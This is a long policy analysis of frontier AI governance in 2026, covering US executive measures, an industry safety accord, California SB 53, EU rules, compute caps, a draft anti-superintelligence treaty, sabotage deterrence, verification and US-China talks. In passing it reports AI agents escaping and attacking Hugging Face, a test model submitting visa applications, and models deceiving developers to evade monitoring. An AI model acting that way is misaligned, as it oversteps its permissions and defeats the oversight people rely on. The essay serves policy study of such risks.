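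The episode shows that the government can take a model off the market very quickly, much as aviation regulators can ground an airliner. But when an aircraft is grounded, its manufacturer and competitors can normally find out what has to be fixed, whereas the criteria for reviewing AI models are secret. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of what a model can attack might help criminals, but developers cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continues Trump's habit of governing through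 broad executive discretion.

Unpredictable penalties can also discourage companies from volunteering information. Suppose a developer gains 2 units from an early government review and loses 20 if its release is blocked. Submitting its model benefits the developer only if doing so raises the chance of a block by less than 10 percentage points. Published criteria would help the developer judge that chance. But a company may also submit its model because it fears what officials will do if it refuses.

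### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. The other three, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, are the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, where Suleyman works, was not among the signatories. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, each company promised four layers of protection:

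1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
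4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

An auditor who finds a serious failure therefore reports it to the board committee, and the process ends there. The accord doesn't set a deadline for repairs, require anyone to inform the government or the public, or penalize a company that does nothing. It also doesn't define a danger threshold, limit the pace of development or say when training must stop. Amodei had called for a slower pace 17 days earlier. He signed anyway but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

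Trump called the accord "morally binding." He also said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. He listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including some that break public promises, so it could give a voluntary accord some legal force.

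Commercial pressure could also weaken all four layers, because the same company builds the controls, employs the internal team, hires the auditor and has the board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then certify that they work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that her concern is justified.

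Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that several of the promised practices were already in place at the companies that signed. Anthropic, which brought in METR's evaluators soon afterwards, probably has to change little to meet the accord's terms, though xAI may have to change more because its safety framework was weaker.

In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to deal with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force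 told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. The commitments are still voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines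 make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is good.

### A body to set common standards

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026. The accord includes no equivalent body, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards together.

Accounting shows what a separate body could add. In the United States a private organisation writes the accounting standards, and the securities regulator requires listed companies to follow them. Experts can therefore revise a technical rule without waiting for Congress, but a company that ignores it still faces a penalty. A second organisation inspects the auditors, and the law bars them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

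An AI standards body could likewise define what counts as a dangerous test result and specify which tests auditors must run. It would need enough people with recent experience of frontier models, and most people with that experience work for the AI companies or have close ties to them. If the companies controlled the body, it might write standards that they already met. Developers could also ignore the standards unless a regulator enforced them.

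### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at regulating frontier models, SB 1047, would have required shutdown capabilities, safety measures before training, annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* criticises SB 53 for dropping the enforceable safety duties.

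SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using these models inside the company. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

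SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, which gives the company's promises legal force, so the criticism that the law has no enforceable safety duties goes too far. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote the accord's outside audit into its framework, skipping the audit could be a violation. However, the company chooses how strict its framework is, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

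The definition of an incident leaves another gap, because a serious warning sign might not be reportable. Losing control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

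### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are separate from the reporting duty for high-risk systems that starts in December 2027. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, which in many cases includes independent outside evaluation.

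The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. If the authorities caught half of all violations and always imposed the maximum, a violation would be profitable in California if it gained the company more than $500,000, and in Europe if it gained more than $600 million. Reputational damage and lawsuits would raise both thresholds, but a few weeks' lead over competitors could easily be worth more than California's fine.

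The EU rules mainly concern models that developers place on the European market. They apply less clearly to a model that a company uses only for its own research, even though such a model could escape or help build its successor. California's law covers internal use more directly but has weaker penalties, so each law partly makes up for the other's gaps.

### Aguirre's combined design

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a set of laws designed to work together. His aim is to prevent superintelligence, at least until people know how to control it, while allowing powerful AI tools that remain under human direction. The design has four parts:

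- Compute accounting requires developers to record and report the computing power they use to train and run large models.
- Compute caps forbid training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second.
- Strict liability makes developers pay for harm from the riskiest systems even if they were not careless. These are systems that combine high autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence.
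- Tiered rules depend on how many of those three properties a system has. A system with none needs no special approval, while one with all three needs approval before training and strong evidence of safety before release.

Compute accounting supports the caps by showing whether a developer has exceeded them. Liability and the tiered rules both give companies a reason to build narrower or less autonomous systems, which would face fewer demands.

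A hypothetical example shows why liability might need the other measures. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $40 million safeguard would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save its developer $50 million on average, more than it costs. If victims had to prove carelessness and succeeded one time in five, it would save only $10 million. If the developer had only $10 billion to lose, it would save at most $5 million even under strict liability. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Caps and prior approval are meant for larger harms, including a catastrophe that killed everyone and so left nobody to sue.

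The main weakness is the use of computing power as a measure of danger. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, which is less than a tenth of Aguirre's cap. Regulators could lower the cap, but would have to keep doing so as methods improved. The tiered rules and strict liability would still apply below the cap, because they depend on what a system can do.

The same disclosure raises a problem for SB 53. Some of Anthropic's most capable models may fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, unless later training, which the law also counts, brings the total computing power used above its threshold. They would probably still exceed the European threshold, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But laws in different places can fail for the same reason if they all rely on computing power. California's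 Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by January 2027.

### Which findings lead to action elsewhere?

The table shows what each measure produces and what has to happen next.

| Measure | What it produces | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | government test results | no published rule |
| Export controls | a ban on supplying a model | withdrawal until officials relent |
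| White House accord | audit reports | the board oversees repairs |
| SB 53 | safety frameworks and incident reports | fines for breaking the law or a company's own framework |
| EU rules | model evaluations and incident reports | fines, required changes or withdrawal |
| Aguirre's design (proposed) | compute records and safety evidence | approval, prohibition or liability |

The strongest links are between measures in the same law. In Europe, an incident report can lead the Commission to investigate and then restrict a model. In California, a company can be fined for breaking its public promises.

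Links between measures are looser. The June order and the export controls gave the government early access to models and a way to block them, but no published rule connects a test result to a block. The Hugging Face attack also led to lawsuits against OpenAI, first a class action filed by a group of lawyers and later a suit by California's attorney general. Courts can force companies to hand over evidence and may order them to pay, but this usually takes years.

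The most obvious gap is that nobody has to tell California or the Commission when an audit under the accord finds that a company's monitoring does not work. If both received the auditor's report, California could compare it with the company's published framework, and the Commission could decide whether to test the model. The audits would then make the laws easier to enforce, and the threat of penalties would give the company's board a stronger reason to act on the findings.

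Incident reports are not widely shared either. California will publish only an annual summary that does not identify companies, starting in 2027. A developer whose model has the same fault as a rival's might wait a year for a general description of it. After a serious failure, regulators can ground similar aircraft, but none of these measures automatically halts similar models at other companies. The Commission could restrict several models, but would have to make a case against each one.

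SB 53 provides for one link to federal law. California can let developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, but no such rule exists so far.

### Prospects in Congress

Congress was at an impasse before the November elections. Duball reports that Trump opposed federal AI legislation and that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, called consensus "elusive". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes some groundwork for legislation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI had published its own plan for a federal framework.

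The Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in November that strong legislation had become much more likely. But a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

A congressional committee could subpoena the secret review framework or a company's audit reports, which would supply some of the missing links without a new law or the president's signature. Congress could also act through the budget. IFP, a think tank, recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. This would help the government check companies' claims for itself, though a spending bill would need the president's signature.

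IFP also wants laws on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the risks of automated AI research. These overlap with the first of Amodei's five principles for legislation. It is harder to say what would happen to state laws. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). This would give companies a single set of rules. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its duties, California could no longer fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks.

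## How could rival states hold one another to a limit?

Congress, the European Commission and the Chinese government cannot stop laboratories outside their jurisdictions from training dangerous models. A government that limits its own developers has to persuade, pay or threaten other governments to do the same, and then check whether they have. Some proposals would ban dangerous training by treaty, and others would deter it by threatening sabotage. A third approach tries to make states feel safe enough not to race or attack.

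### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Its technical governance team has written a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The draft limits how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model:

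| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | no approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | approved methods only, with the code and data reported beforehand and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | forbidden |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing power that makes a model "frontier" under California's law. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computing power as a substitute and set the limit low. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medicine and self-driving cars.

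To make the limits enforceable, each country would have to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would keep a register of the chips, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

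The 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters fits the training limits. With 16 H100s running efficiently, someone could evade the monitoring rule by performing 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that would break the ban.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately for 30 days. The coalition could therefore act faster than most earlier treaties allowed, although either country could block a permanent change.

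As drafted, the consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the council had approved the visit.

The other side would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on what the draft calls protective actions. Any member with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It should try sanctions first if there is time, limit the harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the danger is over. The other members would promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. In effect, China and the United States would each be agreeing in advance to let the other strike its data centres in some cases. Neither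 government seems likely to sign this soon.

Most of the draft's provisions depend on one another. Inspectors need the register to know where to look for forbidden training. The register would soon be out of date without factory monitoring, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If leaving were easy, a country could build up its chip industry as a member and then withdraw. The draft therefore requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea faced no such requirement when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

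Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist, so they propose building up to it in stages. Governments would first build transparency and confidence by tracking chips, developing security features for them, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and not building secret data centres. Countries could also declare their chips in stages, with clusters of more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those of more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but also let cheats spend longer hiding their smaller clusters.

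### Why limits on chips need limits on research

AI improves through better algorithms as well as greater computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴/3ᵗ operations after t years. It would fall to 10²², the level below which no approval is needed, when

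3ᵗ = 100

or t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years. By then, 16 chips could do in about a week what had taken them two years, and the treaty would be letting people build, without any oversight, models it had originally banned.

The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

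The draft therefore restricts research into training general-purpose AI more efficiently, spreading training across many small sites, and improving AI chips. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

Limits on research would achieve little without limits on chips, because developers could still improve their models by scaling up known methods. Monitoring chips would also help enforce the research limits, since inspectors who found an unfamiliar algorithm in a declared training run would have evidence of forbidden research. Each limit makes the other more effective, which is less common among AI safeguards than their supporters often suggest.

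Research is still the harder of the two to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. The draft also offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. But a handful of people trying a completely different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

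Since 2025, AI systems have also taken over more of the research. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, which would be more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought models were not obviously capable enough to require this. By the autumn of 2026, METR's staff believed that AI was the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress. The treaty may therefore already need the more intrusive controls its designers hoped to avoid. Counting human researchers also reveals less when each can direct a large team of AI agents.

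### Countries that stay outside

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how countries outside the treaty could undermine both halves of it. They could accumulate chips, develop better ones, recruit researchers from member countries, and host forbidden work that companies in those countries move abroad. Any advance in algorithms would make small clusters more dangerous wherever they were. Companies outside the treaty could also sell AI services more cheaply because they would avoid compliance costs, and their competitors would then lobby against joining.

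The coalition's main advantage would be the chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the processors, and three companies dominate the special memory those processors need. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to new chips while their old ones wore out or became obsolete. Members could use supervised chips and get help with the cost of monitoring, and they could ban imports of AI services from countries that refused to join. A similar combination of trade restrictions and financial help drew countries into the Montreal Protocol.

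It is harder to keep research from outsiders than chips. The draft bars members and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting forbidden research anywhere, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread. The MIRI team thinks a rogue state with little computing power would need many years to make up for the shortage through better algorithms. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a country with a thousandth of the coalition's computing power would need a little over six years to catch up, assuming the coalition stood still and the country could keep up that pace on its own. That delay would be valuable but might not be enough for a treaty meant to last decades.

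### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang doubt that a voluntary halt would work. They argue that military planners want the very abilities a halt would forbid, and that states will break any treaty that lacks verification and the threat of force. They also reject a secret or national project to build superintelligence first, because rivals would notice and try to stop it.

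Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a country that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already exists to some extent and doesn't need a treaty.

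A threatened state could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers would struggle to protect themselves. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

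Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. Another is nonproliferation, which means tracking chips, protecting model weights and preventing misuse to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The third is competitiveness, which includes making chips at home in case a conflict over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

Deterrence depends on nonproliferation, because a threat that restrains a government may not restrain a terrorist group with a large supply of chips. Nonproliferation could continue without deterrence, since no government wants terrorists to have powerful AI systems. Competitiveness without deterrence would look much like an ordinary arms race. Deterrence also depends on other defences being weak. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting models against terrorists but not trying to secure them against a superpower's spies, partly because the attempt could provoke an attack.

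### Would the threat work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat of attack would deter a rival from developing superintelligence. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence quickly might also be able to prevent the attack that was supposed to deter it. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

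The danger of a false alarm adds up quickly. Suppose each country reassesses the other every three months, and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to build superintelligence. Over three years the two countries make 24 assessments. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

or 71 per cent. If inspections cut the chance of error to 1 per cent, the total falls to 21 per cent. These figures are invented, and a false alarm need not lead to an attack, but they show why deterrence would be much safer with inspections than without them.

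*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these objections. To make threats credible, it relies mainly on hacking and covert sabotage, which might let a state stop one dangerous project without destroying its rival's whole industry. On detection, it argues that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. To limit escalation, it proposes that states make clear in advance how they would respond, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. It also says that the threat of sabotage would make states more willing to accept inspections, and that the standoff is not meant to last for decades.

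The lack of a clear red line is a harder objection to answer. The strategy's most natural candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely without people. But companies are automating their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when this begins. Even with Anthropic's help, METR's staff could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no final solution.

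The treaty and the deterrence strategy overlap more than their proponents' disagreement suggests. The treaty permits sabotage as a last resort, and the deterrence strategy needs inspections to prevent mistakes. They differ most in how they set the limit. The treaty forbids training at a published threshold meant to be well below the danger point, whereas under deterrence each state decides for itself when a rival has come too close. The treaty would sacrifice more progress but make a fatal misunderstanding less likely.

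### Restraint and resilience

Under Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to sabotage each other's AI progress and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. The United States would therefore also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and above all make society more resilient. This would include protecting power grids and computer networks, preparing to keep working during disruptions, and hiding, dispersing and hardening the AI industry so that no single attack could destroy it.

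He thinks the Cold War comparison supports his argument. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could strike back after being attacked, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, by contrast, states would have to stay vulnerable to a first strike and be ready to launch one.

Resilience is the most important part of this design, because without it each country's safety would depend on the other keeping its word. If AI infrastructure could survive an attack, a broken promise would do limited damage. Intelligence gathering matters too, because it would reassure each side that the other was not about to pull far ahead.

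Mazarr's design depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. In that case, no single advance would give one country complete control, and attack would never seem the only option. AI is still much better at some tasks than others, as he predicts, but progress has sped up sharply in 2026, which leaves less time to adapt between steps. His proposal also places no limit on AI development, so it does more to prevent a war over superintelligence than to prevent people from losing control of it.

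The three designs need quite different things from the same buildings:

| | Draft treaty | Deterrence by sabotage | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What restrains a state | a ban, inspections and force as a last resort | fear of sabotage | promises, and less fear of falling behind |
| Data centres | declared and easy to inspect | remote and unfortified | dispersed, hidden and hardened |
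| Most important assumption | inspectors can track both chips and research | states can tell when a rival is close | superintelligence arrives gradually |
| Most damaging part to lose | limits on research | reliable information about rivals | resilience |

A government therefore could not simply adopt the best parts of each. If it hid and dispersed its data centres to protect them, inspectors would have trouble finding them, and its rivals might suspect it of breaking the limit.

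### Climbing from narrow bans to pacing

Amodei has proposed a series of agreements with authoritarian states that would start with narrow bans and could end with limits on the pace of all frontier AI development. Each agreement could make the next one easier, as happened when countries tightened their limits on CFCs. For example, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would require the United States and China to give up little, and would give them practice in checking each other's conduct before they tried more ambitious agreements.

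But a promise that is cheap to keep says little about an expensive one. Suppose the United States thinks China 50 per cent likely to honour a limit on frontier training, and would need to think it more than two-thirds likely before accepting one itself, as in the assurance game. The two countries first try a narrow ban. If China would honour the wider limit, it will certainly honour the narrow ban. If it would cheat on the wider limit, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will honour the narrow ban anyway. When China does honour it, the United States should raise its estimate to

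0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

which is enough to go on. If the ban is so easy to keep that even a future cheat would honour it 80 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 56 per cent. The lower rungs therefore have to involve some real sacrifice, or at least some real inspection, if they are to lead to the higher ones.

Amodei's ladder of agreements would still be useful if countries stopped partway. The same is true of the draft treaty's early stages, but not of its central limits, because the limit on chips loses its value without the limit on research. However, the ladder could take too long. If each agreement took a year to negotiate and another year to test, the countries might still be on the second or third agreement when superintelligence arrived.

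### What could inspectors see?

Large data centres are easy to find because they use a great deal of electricity and often appear in public reports, but smaller ones are harder to find. For each cluster, the table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard it would be to find and the time it would need for two sizes of training run. The times assume the same efficiency as their figures for 16 chips, which may be optimistic for the largest clusters.

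| H100 chips, or the equivalent | How easy to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | may be quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

A country that hid 1,000 chips could break the draft treaty's limit in under two weeks, but it would need about three years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Verification is therefore much better at preventing a secret project of that size than at enforcing the treaty's limit. The California threshold is 100 times higher than the treaty's limit, which leaves a margin of safety, but unrestrained progress in algorithms would eliminate that margin in about four years.

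Inspectors who have found a data centre must still work out what its chips are doing. Heat, power use and network traffic give some clues. With the methods of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange far more data than running one did, so inspectors could require slow connections between chips, which would let the owners run old models but not train new ones. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, as it does for customers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity and that some verification methods may not work.

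Inspectors inside the building could learn much more. They could read the training code, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. But they might also learn commercial and military secrets. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to less of the building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector that examines everything on site but reports only whether the facility is following the rules. Each country would then have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

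The chips themselves could help in future. A chip can find its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features secure enough to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think that until then, verification would need people on site, or the chips would have to be switched off.

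These methods can compensate for one another's failures. For example, a whistleblower might reveal a data centre that satellites had missed. But better algorithms weaken nearly all of the methods at once, because they allow a smaller project that needs fewer chips, uses less power and employs fewer people who might talk. Adding inspectors would do little to prevent this common-cause failure.

### What the United States and China have agreed

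Diplomacy between the United States and China on AI is still at an early stage, and economic officials have led much of it. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials meeting in New York discussed early warnings and sharing information about risks.

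President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

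The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to AI throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about systems that far exceed human ability.

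All three designs could use the incident channel. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government also can't warn its rival about an incident that a company has not reported to it. Even when a warning is sent, it can't prove by itself that an attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

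China has described its dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). But China also called Amodei's plan for pacing AI development a Cold War tactic. Its stated position therefore favours talks and human control in principle, but does not accept a limit on how fast it may develop AI.

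The American position is similar in practice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

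Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China. The draft treaty would grant access to chips in return for accepting inspections, whereas current American policy restricts China's access without offering it such a bargain.

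The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it wouldn't limit how capable AI becomes. It would also be very hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or just approved it.

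IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines with China on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technical side. These steps wouldn't commit either country to a limit, but they could shorten the delay if both countries later wanted one.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

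Smaller powers and companies have tried to move ahead without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. TNW reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

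The companies' signatures may matter more than the countries', since OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models and most signatory governments have no frontier developer at home. Shared alerts could spread news of a dangerous fault faster than California's annual summary will. But signatory companies still compete with Google and Meta, which have not signed, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide how much testing to accept.

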